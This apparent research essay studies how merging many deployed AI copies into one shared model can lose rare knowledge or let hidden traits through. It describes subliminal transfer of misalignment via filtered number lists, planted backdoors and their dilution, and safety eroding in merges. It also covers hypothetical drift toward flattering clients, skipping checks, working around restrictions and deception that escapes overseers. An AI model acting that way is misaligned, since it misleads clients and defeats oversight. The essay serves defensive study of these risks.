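Keeping some diversity helped a little, and the independent networks together did best, though running them takes three or ten times as much compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues suggest that averaging spreads useful features from one network to the rest. The benefit was small when they fine-tuned already trained networks, which is how deployed copies would learn.

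All the networks learned from the same pictures, so the experiment gives little evidence about rare knowledge. Pulling every network toward the average doesn't change the average, so a change that one network in ten made still enters the final model at a tenth of its size. The network also gradually loses its own change if it stops practising. With a 1% pull every ten steps, half of its difference from the average is gone after about 690 steps. Partial pulling gives a copy more time to use what it has learned, and perhaps to pass it on, but doesn't protect rare learning in the merge itself.

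### Keeping the learning in separate parts

A developer can avoid this loss by storing each copy's learning in its own adapter or expert network and using a router to choose one for each question. This keeps every specialist intact, as the SKILL agents did with their separate heads. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares weight averaging to blending inheritance, the old theory that children are a mixture of their parents' traits. Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would soon dilute any rare variation. For knowledge that most copies have, however, the paper argues that averaging is safer than inheriting from one copy at random, since that copy might lack it.

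Separate parts can also score much better than a single merge. On five language tasks in *MIN-Merging* (2025), a single TIES merge averaged 65.9%, while two methods that store extra weights for each task averaged 82.4% and 83.3%. The higher-scoring one added 20 megabytes per task to a model of about 2 gigabytes, so storage would again become a problem with a thousand tasks. According to the report on *Command A* (2025), Cohere's language model for businesses, merging let teams build specialists independently and needed less memory than routing.

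Separate parts also make it harder to combine knowledge. Suppose one adapter has learned that a client's parcels go through a certain depot, and another has learned that the depot is closed on Fridays. If a router picks only one adapter, the model can't infer that the parcels won't move on Friday. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that adding adapters with separate facts doesn't enable this kind of inference either, and extends the argument to linear merging.

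Whether a routed system is one mind depends on what its parts have in common. If habits such as asking permission and refusing harmful requests stay in the shared weights, the parts may behave alike even though they contain different knowledge. But training an adapter on a job can change those habits too, and then the system could treat two similar requests differently because the router sent them to different parts. The developer would have to test each adapter's conduct as well as its knowledge.

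### A test for erasure

A developer can measure suppression before merging real copies by planting knowledge in a trial fleet. The trial below uses 100 copies.

1. **Invent the knowledge.** Write 800 facts about imaginary companies, so that the shared model can't already know them. Add some skills, such as reading a made-up file format, and some real facts that the shared model almost gets right.
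2. **Plant it at different shares.** Teach 100 of the invented facts to one copy each, another 100 to two copies each, and further sets to 5, 10, 25, 50 and all 100 copies. Teach the last 100 to nobody. Each copy would learn 193 facts on average, alongside its ordinary job. Copies that learn the same fact should learn it from different texts, as they would in real work.
3. **Check the copies first.** Leave out any fact that a copy failed to learn, as Rahamim and colleagues did, because a merge can't erase what was never there.
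4. **Merge the copies.** Use the intended merge rule, and separately retrain the old shared model on all the copies' logs for comparison.
5. **Calculate retention.** This is the earlier share of the available gain, with test scores instead of errors and with *C*, the score of the copies that learned the facts, in place of pooled retraining:

retention = (*M* − *S*) / (*C* − *S*).

Subtracting *S* removes credit for lucky guesses. On a test with eight choices per question, guessing scores 12.5% on average. If the copies scored 95% and the merged model 30%, retention would be 21%, whereas dividing 30 by 95 would give 32%.

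6. **Plot retention against the share of copies that had each fact.** A straight line from 0 to 1 means that the merge dilutes knowledge in proportion. A curve that stays near 0 and then rises sharply means that knowledge needs a minimum number of copies to survive. Plot the probability of the right answer as well, since a fact can weaken for some time before the answer changes.

Each question must be answerable only with the planted knowledge. In one of Zaman and colleagues' experiments, a model could solve the same test with either of two shortcuts, so accuracy hardly changed even though the merge had replaced one shortcut with the other.

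Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest roughly what the plot might look like. In a plain average, 75 out of 100 copies with identical updates have the same effect as one copy with 75% of the weight, and at that weight the Qwen merge kept 51% of the planted trait. If a client's rules behaved the same way, a merge would keep only about half of them even if three-quarters of the copies had learned them. The developer could then store in notes or adapters anything that fewer copies had learned, or teach it to the shared model by distillation. The developer should run the trial on a private branch, because a successful merge would teach the shared model false facts about made-up companies.

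## Checking what a merge lets through unnoticed

A merge can also bring unwanted traits into the shared model. In his interview with Patel, Sutton warned that what an AI's copies learn, whether about a new game or about Indonesia, "could have hidden goals" and might take over the original AI instead of adding to it. He treated this as a cybersecurity question and left it open.

Patel raises a more practical version of the question in the Dwarkesh Podcast's predictions for continual learning. If a laboratory pools lessons from every user's sessions, some users may try to manipulate the model's inclinations or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. He has no solution either. He compares the laboratory to parents, who can only hope that a child's common sense and basic values will hold up against ideas from outside the home. He also suggests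 that governments inspect laboratories monthly or quarterly, because a model that changes every day has no single release to check.

A trait can get through because nobody recognises it in what a copy sends back, or because the merge mixes the copies' contributions so thoroughly that nobody can tell which copy supplied it. The developer needs different safeguards for these two problems, and a safeguard for one can make the other worse.

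### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the first problem in *Subliminal Learning*, with an experiment that many teams have since repeated:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A fresh instance of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction.
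5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher that loves owls often names owls as its favorite animal. Misaligned teachers could pass on their misalignment in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different models. To explain this, the researchers argued mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

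A tiny network shows how this can happen. Its two weights, *u* and *v*, both start at 1. The network answers questions about numbers with *u* and questions about animals with *u* + *v*, so its answers are 1 and 2. Suppose training a teacher to give a higher answer about animals moves both weights to 1.5, so its answers become 1.5 and 3. A student with the original weights then trains only on the teacher's number answer, which moves *u* to 1.5 and leaves *v* at 1. The student's animal answer rises to 2.5, half the teacher's increase, although the student trained on no data about animals.

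A different network might use a weight of 1 for numbers and a separate weight of 2 for animals. It starts with the same answers, but training it on the teacher's number answer doesn't change its answer about animals. Deployed copies resemble the first case, because they start from the same weights as the shared model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the common start matters. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, and some of these versions had the same random starting weights or had read their training text in the same order. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal, while control students trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how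 large the gain typically was in those cases.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Unrelated models can therefore pass traits to each other, but usually weakly. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language skills. The first row is the one that applies to a fleet.

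A shared starting point mattered less when the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored each possible next token. When Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the training text and the text itself, every student taught this way picked up some of the preference, and students whose teacher was the same model had no consistent advantage. When they also tried larger models and other model families, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This kind of distillation would let copies with different designs teach one shared model. Removing animal names from the scores sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

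### From favourite animals to harmful conduct

Harmful behavior can pass from one model to another in the same way as a preference for owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give bad answers in one kind of work, such as tutoring on medical subjects. These models then taught students that began as copies of the original, well-behaved model, using only harmless prompts. The students became misaligned, and the effect was stronger when the teacher scored text the students wrote than when the students trained on text the teacher wrote.

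The misconduct spread most to requests for the same kind of work. A student whose teacher had misbehaved as a tutor was more likely to misbehave when tutoring on other subjects than when summarising medical text. Changing the prompts altered how much misconduct the student inherited, but the teacher determined the kinds of work in which it appeared. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the content of the data. They also found that an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's conduct across many kinds of request.

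These results mean that an overseer could read all of a copy's raw logs, find nothing wrong, and still pass the copy's misconduct to the shared model by training it on those logs. Having copies return weights instead of text does not avoid the problem, because the weight update then contains the trait directly.

A better filter helps only in part. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions while favouring, for instance, the United Kingdom. A rule-based filter removes answers that mention the favoured subject, and a second model, told what to look for, removes answers with subtler signs of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. Later work found that careful readers can often spot traces of it in those answers, so the filtering probably missed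 some visible evidence.

In another variant, the researchers use existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of having the teacher write new data. They keep the pairs that a biased model would be most inclined to agree with, and a student trained on this selection takes on the bias. If deployed copies helped choose which of their sessions to send back, their choices might pass on a trait in the same way.

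### Why replications disagree

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in the open models Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1. It disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of an adapter, and it was weak for adapters of very low or very high rank. They concluded that the effect was too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

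Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the learning rate, because adapters of different ranks need different rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the preference grew steadily stronger as the rank fell. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable.

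Adapters were only one of the causes. Students with a rank-256 adapter hardly acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but when Feng and colleagues penalised large weight changes, they acquired it about as strongly as students with a rank-8 adapter, or more so. Training on more lists also strengthened the effect, though repeating the same lists did not. With far more lists, the trait also appeared in students whose weights were all trained. Tang and colleagues also saw it in Pythia under full training. Feng and colleagues suspect that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate habits.

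Small adapters and penalties on large changes are standard ways to protect what a model already knows, and adapters also kept the barriers between copies low in experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues. But both methods strengthened hidden transfer in Feng's experiments, which creates a conflict for a developer who trains the shared model on text from its copies.

Lack of data would not protect the shared model either. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of generated examples. At roughly 50 tokens each, 25,800 lists come to about 1.3 million tokens. The deployed copy in the earlier bandwidth example handles that many in about nine hours. When Tang's teachers scored their students' text, a few hundred distinct passages produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

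### Where to look for a hidden trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the signals between a model's layers. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's signals in roughly one direction, and that training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's signals in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

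They also tested 16 animals on each of three models. Students tended to pick up preferences for the animals whose vectors could directly change the model's stated preference. For four animals the vector had no effect, and no student acquired the preference.

A developer could use this to check a merge by computing the direction for each unwanted trait in the shared model, such as flattery or concealment, and measuring whether training on the copies' text had moved the model's signals that way. The check would cover only traits the developer had thought of and that correspond to a single direction. The theory also has gaps. Blank and colleagues concluded that plain gradient descent could not pass on the trait in language models, but Tang and colleagues later saw it happen in Pythia.

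The wording of a behavioural test can also change its result. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, with a short standing instruction telling each student which assistant it was. One group was told that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. With a rank-8 adapter, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% when the instruction named Qwen instead. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A tester who used only the Qwen instruction would have concluded that the student disliked wolves.

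Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between direct and indirect questions. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. A developer should therefore test the shared model under the instructions its copies worked with, on the kinds of work they did, and with both direct questions and open-ended requests. The developer should also run the same tests on the old shared model. Training a control model on text from copies that lack the suspected trait, as Tang and colleagues did, would also help, because any further training can change a model's answers somewhat.

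### Safety that fades in the merge

Merging weights can make a model less safe even without a hidden channel. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merge rules in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and found that the rules passed on misalignment along with expertise, so a single misaligned model could reduce the merged model's safety. The paper proposes treating safety as one more skill. The developer generates questions that a safe model should refuse, adds them to questions in each specialist model's field, and adjusts the merge until the result does well on both.

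According to *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when all the data is harmless. Many copies in a fleet might therefore lose a little of their caution in similar ways while doing ordinary work. A plain average would keep nearly all of that shared loss, just as it keeps shared knowledge, and would dilute the influence of a few copies that had remained careful.

*SafeMERGE* repairs such a model layer by layer, comparing each fine-tuned layer with a safety-trained version and mixing in the safe layer only where the two have diverged. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues report in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that interpolating between a specialist's update and a safety update made the specialist safer while preserving its skill. For a fleet, the developer would keep a safety update from a trusted version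 of the shared model and add some of it at each merge. This restores refusals but may weaken what the copies learned, so the developer would still need to test the merged model on every job.

Merging a safety-trained model with the base model it was trained from has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested mixtures containing 10% to 90% of each, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

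The merge weakened the model's restraint without changing what it knew. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell until they settled near the base model's own level, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

The paper argues that this adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and any mixture should be at least as safe as that model. But a laboratory may keep its shared model private, in which case outsiders cannot download it. The claim about mixtures is an assumption, and it would not cover a copy whose work had made it less safe than the base model.

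Automatic filters can miss this kind of decline. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes plain merges whose answers toxicity classifiers scored as acceptable, although other measurements showed that the merged model had drifted from the safe model used to make it.

### Merging as a cure for planted behaviour

Dilution can be useful when only one copy has a harmful trait. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, trained five copies of BERT to judge film reviews and gave each a different backdoor. When a review contained a copy's trigger, such as an inserted sentence, the copy called it negative. The triggers worked on 95.0% of altered reviews on average, but on 23.1% after the researchers averaged the five copies with one clean copy. The clean copy alone misjudged 18.4% of the same reviews, so little of the planted behaviour remained. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from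 92.4% to 92.9%.

| Task | Triggers before merging | After merging six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive language | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Matching questions to answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

The defence's main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing the trigger. But each trigger had only a sixth of the weight in these merges. When Arora and colleagues averaged one compromised copy with one clean one, the triggers still worked on 35% to 66% of altered reviews. Because planted behaviours can survive merging, the merged model still needs testing. Zhou and Rodolà's later results with larger models fit this pattern.

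### When the server sees only the sum

Privacy protections can make it impossible to find out which copy contributed a trait. In secure aggregation, the server learns the total of all the updates but no individual one. For example, the toy network's two updates are +0.18 and +0.04. The two copies privately agree on a random number, say 7.30. The first adds it to its update and sends 7.48, and the second subtracts it and sends −7.26. The server learns little from either message alone, but they add up to 0.22, and half of that is the correct average of 0.11.

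With more copies, every pair agrees on its own random number. One copy in the pair adds the number to its message and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total. Working systems use a form of arithmetic that makes each masked message look completely random. They also let the remaining copies cancel the masks of any copy that disconnects halfway through.

Giving the server only the sum of the copies' updates suits phone owners, and it might persuade companies to pool what their agents learn without showing one another their business. It goes further than McMahan and colleagues' suggestion that the server discard updates after use, because the server never receives individual updates. But the developer then can't test one copy's update, compare it with the others, or subtract it after an incident. If the shared model picks up a bad behavior, the developer has only the sum to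 investigate.

A compromise is to add up the updates in groups. With 1,000 copies in 100 groups of ten, the server would see 100 totals and could test each one. A suspicious total would narrow the search to ten copies. Each client would have less privacy, since its update would be hidden among ten instead of a thousand. A company that owns all the copies has little reason to give up a record of each copy's update.

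### Limiting what one copy can change

Clipping limits the influence of each copy. The developer sets a maximum length *C* and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

clipped update = update × min(1, *C* / length of update).

If the maximum update length *C* is 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while an update of length 0.8 stays the same. In a plain average of 1,000 copies, one copy can move the shared model by at most *C*/1,000, no matter what happened to that copy.

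Clipping protects much less against copies that make the same mistake. If 100 of the 1,000 copies learn the same false lesson from a misleading document, they can move the average by 100 × *C*/1,000 = 0.1*C* at each merge. If the other 900 copies learn unrelated things, so that their updates are perpendicular to one another and each has length *C*, their combined contribution to the average has length √900 × *C*/1,000 = 0.03*C*. The false lesson would then move the shared model more than three times as far as everything else the copies learned.

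The limit also depends on the merge rule. If the developer adds the updates instead of averaging them, one copy can move the model by the full *C*. TIES can come close to this, because it would protect a corrupted copy's changes in the same way it protects a client's filing rules.

Clipping can also remove some of what honest copies learned, because a copy that learned an unusual amount in a month will often have a long update. With secure aggregation, the server can't measure individual updates, so each copy would have to clip its own, and the developer would need a way to prove that each copy had done so.

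### The average and the median

Another safeguard replaces the mean with the median, the middle value when the copies' changes to a weight are put in order. Suppose five copies change one weight by 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The mean would change the merged weight by 2 because of a single copy, while the median would leave it unchanged.

| Changes reported by five copies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 |
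| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 10 |

The median ignores a minority but switches completely once a majority agrees. In a larger fleet, it also limits the influence of the 100 misled copies better than the mean does. Suppose they all report 10, while the other 900 report normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean moves to about 1, and the median to only about 0.14. If the misled copies reported 1,000 instead, the mean would rise to about 100 and the median would stay at about 0.14.

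But the calculation is the same whether the 10 is a corruption or a discovery, so a rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish a rare mistake from rare knowledge. If one copy has found a better way to check invoices, the median discards it entirely, whereas the mean keeps at least a fifth. A plain average across a hundred copies already dilutes a client's private filing rules almost to nothing, and a median would be worse.

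The developer can use the median to choose which copies to examine, but not which updates to discard. If a copy's update lies far from the median, the developer keeps it out of the merge while testing the copy on its own job and on the safety tests, and reads the part of the copy's log where the change arose. If the lesson is sound, the developer can teach it to the shared model directly or store it as a note. With a thousand copies, this works only if few of them stand out. If copies that specialize in different jobs all look unusual, the developer can compare each with copies that do similar work.

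### Tracing a trait to its source

When a trait reaches the shared model, the developer needs to know which copies it came from. The simplest approach is to take the test that revealed the trait and run it on every stored copy. A thousand copies would need a thousand runs, but the test already exists. The developer should test each copy with the instructions it worked under, since Nief's students could look normal under any other instructions.

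Some traits may appear only after several updates combine, in which case every copy could pass the test. The developer can then rebuild the merge without half of the copies and test the result. If the trait disappears, the omitted half contains something the trait needs, and the developer can divide that half again. Finding a single responsible copy among a thousand would take about ten rebuilds. If the trait weakens but persists no matter which half is left out, many copies contribute to it. This is the likelier explanation after a plain average of a thousand copies, because one copy's change would be too diluted to notice. The developer would then look for something those copies had in common, such as a document, a customer or a faulty reward.

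Rebuilding a merge requires the old shared model, every copy's update and the exact merge settings. If an unwanted trait came from training on text the copies wrote, subtracting updates won't remove it. The developer would have to go back to the model from before that training and repeat the training without the suspect text. That text may look harmless, so the developer can find it only if the log records which copy wrote each passage and which weights that copy had at the time.

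## Repeating the merge over many rounds

A merge can pass every test and still slightly shift the shared model's aims. If each merge shifts them in the same direction, the small shifts add up. A developer who merges once a month makes 50 merges in just over four years, and one on Cursor's five-hour cycle would make 50 in about ten days.

### A toy model of drift

Suppose one number measures how readily the model tells clients what they want to hear, and the shared model starts at 0. In every round, this number rises by 0.2 in each of 100 copies, because all their clients reward a little flattery. Differences between the copies' clients also shift each copy's number by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1. The developer then averages the copies, and the next round starts from the average.

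After *t* rounds with *K* copies:

common shift = 0.2*t*
random error of a copy that never merges = √*t*
random error of the shared model = √(*t*/*K*)

| Rounds | Common shift | Random error without merging | Random error of the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 40 | 14.1 | 1.4 |

After 50 rounds, merging has cut the random error from about 7.1 to about 0.7 but left the common shift at 10, so the copies stay similar to each other while moving together away from where they started.

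A developer who compared the copies only with one another would miss the shared model's drift. Two copies that merge every round typically differ by about 1.4 just before a merge and are identical just after it, whether in round 1 or round 500. Copies that never merge would typically differ by 10 after 50 rounds, and that disagreement would be a useful warning. Suppose the habit becomes dangerous above 5. By round 10, about 17 of 100 separate copies would be above 5, while the shared model would still be near 2. By round 40, the shared model would be near 8, so every new copy would start above 5, but about a third of the separate copies would still be below it.

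Comparing each merged model with the one before it doesn't help much either. Suppose the developer rejects any merge that moves the habit by more than 0.5. The average merge moves it by 0.2, with a random error of 0.1, so the rule would reject about one merge in 700 and the total shift would still reach 10. Comparing each merged model with the original works better. After four merges the shift is 0.8 and its random error is 0.2, so a precise enough test would detect it.

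The developer could also pull the model back at every merge, for instance by adding some of the safety update from a trusted version. If each merge moved the habit 10% of the way back to its original value, the habit would settle at 1.8. But pulling back all the weights would weaken useful learning too. A lesson that the copies had stopped practising would lose half its strength in about seven merges.

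### What the toy model leaves out

The model's main assumption is that merging averages aims as if they were numbers, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Zhou and Rodolà's equal merges, a harmful trait survived if both parents had it, as the model predicts, but a trait found in only one parent faded far faster than simple averaging would predict.

Some aims can't be averaged. If one copy asks its manager before deleting a file and another asks the client, the merged model might ask both or neither. Merging can also combine traits into behavior that no copy showed. If one copy learned to work around a blocked website and another learned to finish tasks no matter what, the merged model might work around restrictions to finish a task. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), a speculative paper on joining people's brains, suggests that even minds with the same core preferences may interact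 unexpectedly once joined and form new preferences that nobody could have foreseen.

The copies' random movements are also independent of each other in the model, whereas real copies read the same news and meet the same popular tricks. If 10% of the variance in each round came from events that affected every copy equally, the shared model's random error after 50 rounds would be 2.3 instead of 0.7, and adding more copies would hardly reduce it.

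The common shift may not stay at 0.2. The drift might slow down, since a model can only become so flattering. It could also speed up if clients came to expect flattery and rewarded it more.

### Which copies the merge favours

The toy model gives every copy an equal say. Federated averaging usually counts each copy in proportion to its examples, and Decoupled DiLoCo gives more weight to workers that have processed more text. If *n* is a copy's weight in the merge and *u* is its change, then

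merged change = average of *u* + (covariance of *n* and *u*) / (average of *n*).

Suppose 80 copies complete 100 tasks each and check their work, while 20 learn to skip the checks and complete 300 tasks each. If the habit of skipping checks is scored as 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, a plain average moves the shared model by 0.2, but an average weighted by tasks moves it by 0.43. The extra 0.23 comes from the covariance term. The same term appears in the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population.

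Even a weak link between a copy's habits and how much experience it sends back keeps the random differences between copies from canceling completely. In the toy model, suppose a copy one unit more flattering than the rest sends back 10% more experience, because pleased clients give it more work. The random differences then add about 0.1 to the shift at every merge, so after 50 merges the shared model would be near 15 instead of 10.

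Large updates have a similar advantage. In a plain average, an update three times as long moves the model three times as far, and TIES and MagMax favour large changes by design. Clipping would cap the length of each update but not the number of updates, so a client running 300 copies would still outweigh a client running one.

All this follows from the arithmetic of the merge rules, but the link between agents' habits and the size or number of their updates is a conjecture. So is the idea that the process would feed on itself, with a favoured habit producing ever more updates that strengthen it. Every copy restarts from the same weights after a merge, so no copy has descendants of its own, and any advantage has to arise again from new differences between the copies. The first DiLoCo experiment merged 128 times, but its researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not its aims.

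A developer could test the conjecture by planting a harmless habit, such as a stock closing phrase, in the copies with the most work. The developer would run 20 merges with equal weights and, separately, 20 with weights based on tasks, then compare how often the two shared models used the phrase.

Sotala and Valpola argue that selection among whole minds could be much stronger. They imagine software versions of human minds that earn wages and can be copied for a fee. If the best worker in a profession were 0.1% more effective than the second best, every employer might copy the best one, giving that mind a multimillionfold advantage. They also expect minds that don't care about preserving a separate identity to spread, because such minds would agree to merge. They offer no data for either claim. The first claim also depends on employers choosing one mind and rejecting the rest, whereas a merge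 takes something from every copy.

### Replacing each copy with a fresh one

The surest way to stop drift from building up is to discard the changed copies and start again from a saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed this for emulations, software that would mimic particular human brains closely enough to do their work. An operator would save an emulation in a known state and study copies of it through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. The operator would then run as many copies as the work required, replacing each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state. The copies would consent to being deleted because they cared more about their shared aims than about their own survival. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism.

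In the toy model, each copy would end its round about 0.2 from the start, with a random error of 1, and its replacement would begin at 0 again. Neither the shift nor anything the copies had learned could accumulate from round to round. Chatbots with frozen weights already work much like this, since every conversation starts from the same tested weights.

For longer jobs, Shulman would let an emulation learn what the job requires, then save its new state and run short-lived copies of that. He also suggests trying different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Both methods accumulate learning by passing on what one or a few copies learned.

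If the developer picked one of the 100 copies at random as the template after each round, the drift would return, and the fleet would wander as far as a single copy that never merged. Picking the best performer could be worse. If performance had a correlation of only 0.1 with flattery, the best of 100 copies would be about 0.25 more flattering than the average copy, and after 50 rounds the fleet would have moved by about 22.5. The table compares the policies in the toy model after 50 rounds.

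| Policy | Shift in the shared aim | Random error | What becomes of the copies' learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies never merge | 10 | 7.1 | Each copy keeps its own |
| Plain average | 10 | 0.7 | Common lessons survive, and each copy's private ones shrink to 1% |
| Average weighted by output, with a weak link to flattery | about 15 | 0.7 | Busy copies count for more |
| Average with a 10% pull back | 1.8 | 0.2 | Like the plain average, but lessons fade without practice |
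| One random copy becomes the template | 10 | 7.1 | One copy's learning survives whole and the rest disappears |
| Best performer becomes the template | about 22.5 | 7.1 | The best performer's learning survives whole |
| Reset to the saved state | 0 | 0 | None survives in the weights |

Shulman's loyalty tests would reduce the drift in the template rows, because the operator could reject a template that had moved too far. The tests would have to compare each template with the first saved state, for the same reason as with merges.

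Forgetting can also be useful. Shulman imagines two rival countries that let joint teams of emulations inspect their territory for forbidden weapons. If the operators regularly returned the inspectors to a saved state, neither country would have to fear that an inspector might use what it had seen to help an attack. A law firm might likewise want to reset an agent that had read its clients' files.

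Resetting copies to a saved state preserves bad aims just as well as good ones. Shulman observes that copies of one saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, all with the same views. Those copies could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, depending on who chose the saved state.

The economist Robin Hanson's main practical objection, in his Overcoming Bias reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that short-lived copies of one mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies could instead specialise in different jobs, but Hanson doubts that anyone could easily combine them again into one mind with everything they had learned. The copy that does best on an average of all tasks may also be much worse at each task than that task's specialist. The merging results partly support him, because weight averaging can combine digital copies but loses most of what each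 specialist gained when there are dozens of different tasks.

Hanson also doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. To him, Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that every part of a system could easily share. Hanson replies that when parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with everything else, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. A network's weights look more like his picture, because training adjusts the same numbers for skills and for conduct.

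Hanson also questions how much shared values help. Successful species and organisations have often enforced loyalty within a body or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. People can cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade without sharing values, and sharing values doesn't guarantee good coordination. Minds built for total loyalty might also lose other abilities, such as mental agility.

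He concedes that workers doing a similar range of tasks would naturally be copies of one trained mind and would find it easier to agree. For a fleet, this suggests one shared model for each profession. In the toy model with ten groups of ten copies, each group's model has a random error of 2.2 after 50 rounds, so two groups would typically differ by about 3.2. The copies within each group would stay alike, but the company's ten models would slowly drift apart.

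### Stored judges and error correction

Shulman later worked with Finnveden and Riedel on *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether AI could let an institution, such as a government, pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper's answer depends partly on a policy that lets most systems keep learning but leaves final decisions to stored minds that don't. The institution would save one or more AI systems, or emulated people, that understood its goals in detail. Whenever a new or important question arose, it would start these judges from their saved state and ask them. They could not have drifted, because they would have learned nothing since they were saved.

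An AI judge that has been switched off for years needs a briefing, and the briefing could sway it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies of the judge, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them debate. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. Systems that don't need long experience to do their work would return to a tested state often. Those that do would have supervisors with less experience, which could block a catastrophic action even if they couldn't judge every detail.

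The paper also relies on digital error correction to protect the institution's stored data. In its simplest form, the computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of corruption, at least two will be corrupted only about 0.03% of the time, and more copies reduce the risk further. The method assumes that errors are discrete and mostly independent. A meteor that destroyed the computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would store the copies in different places.

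Error correction protects the stored judge but doesn't prevent drift in a system that learns, because training changes the weights on purpose. When a copy adjusts a weight from 2 to 2.18, there is no hardware error to fix, so error correction preserves 2.18. Comparing the copy with the stored original would reveal the difference, but not whether it was a useful lesson or a change of aims. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore treats changes in values through learning as a separate problem. An AI system must learn facts and new ways of working, and if its values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, that learning may alter them. It may also shift the meaning of a concept in the system's goals.

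Majority votes among learning systems have a similar limit. The paper recommends them against drift that is effectively random, and the toy model shows why they only help with that kind. If 100 copies that never merged voted on whether to flatter a client, and each voted yes once its habit passed 5, the majority would switch to yes at about round 25. The shared model of a merging fleet would pass 5 at about the same time, while a judge stored in round 0 would still vote no.

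For a fleet, the developer could keep the original shared model as the judge and compare its answers to a set of dilemmas with those of each merged model. After many merges, however, the new model would know about laws, products and clients that the original did not, so many of their disagreements would be legitimate. The new model might also have become more capable than the original, which would make deception harder to catch. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests raising ability in small steps, with several slightly weaker testers examining each stronger system. Those testers would have to be recent models, which share most of the accumulated drift, so the developer would still need to test against the original as well.

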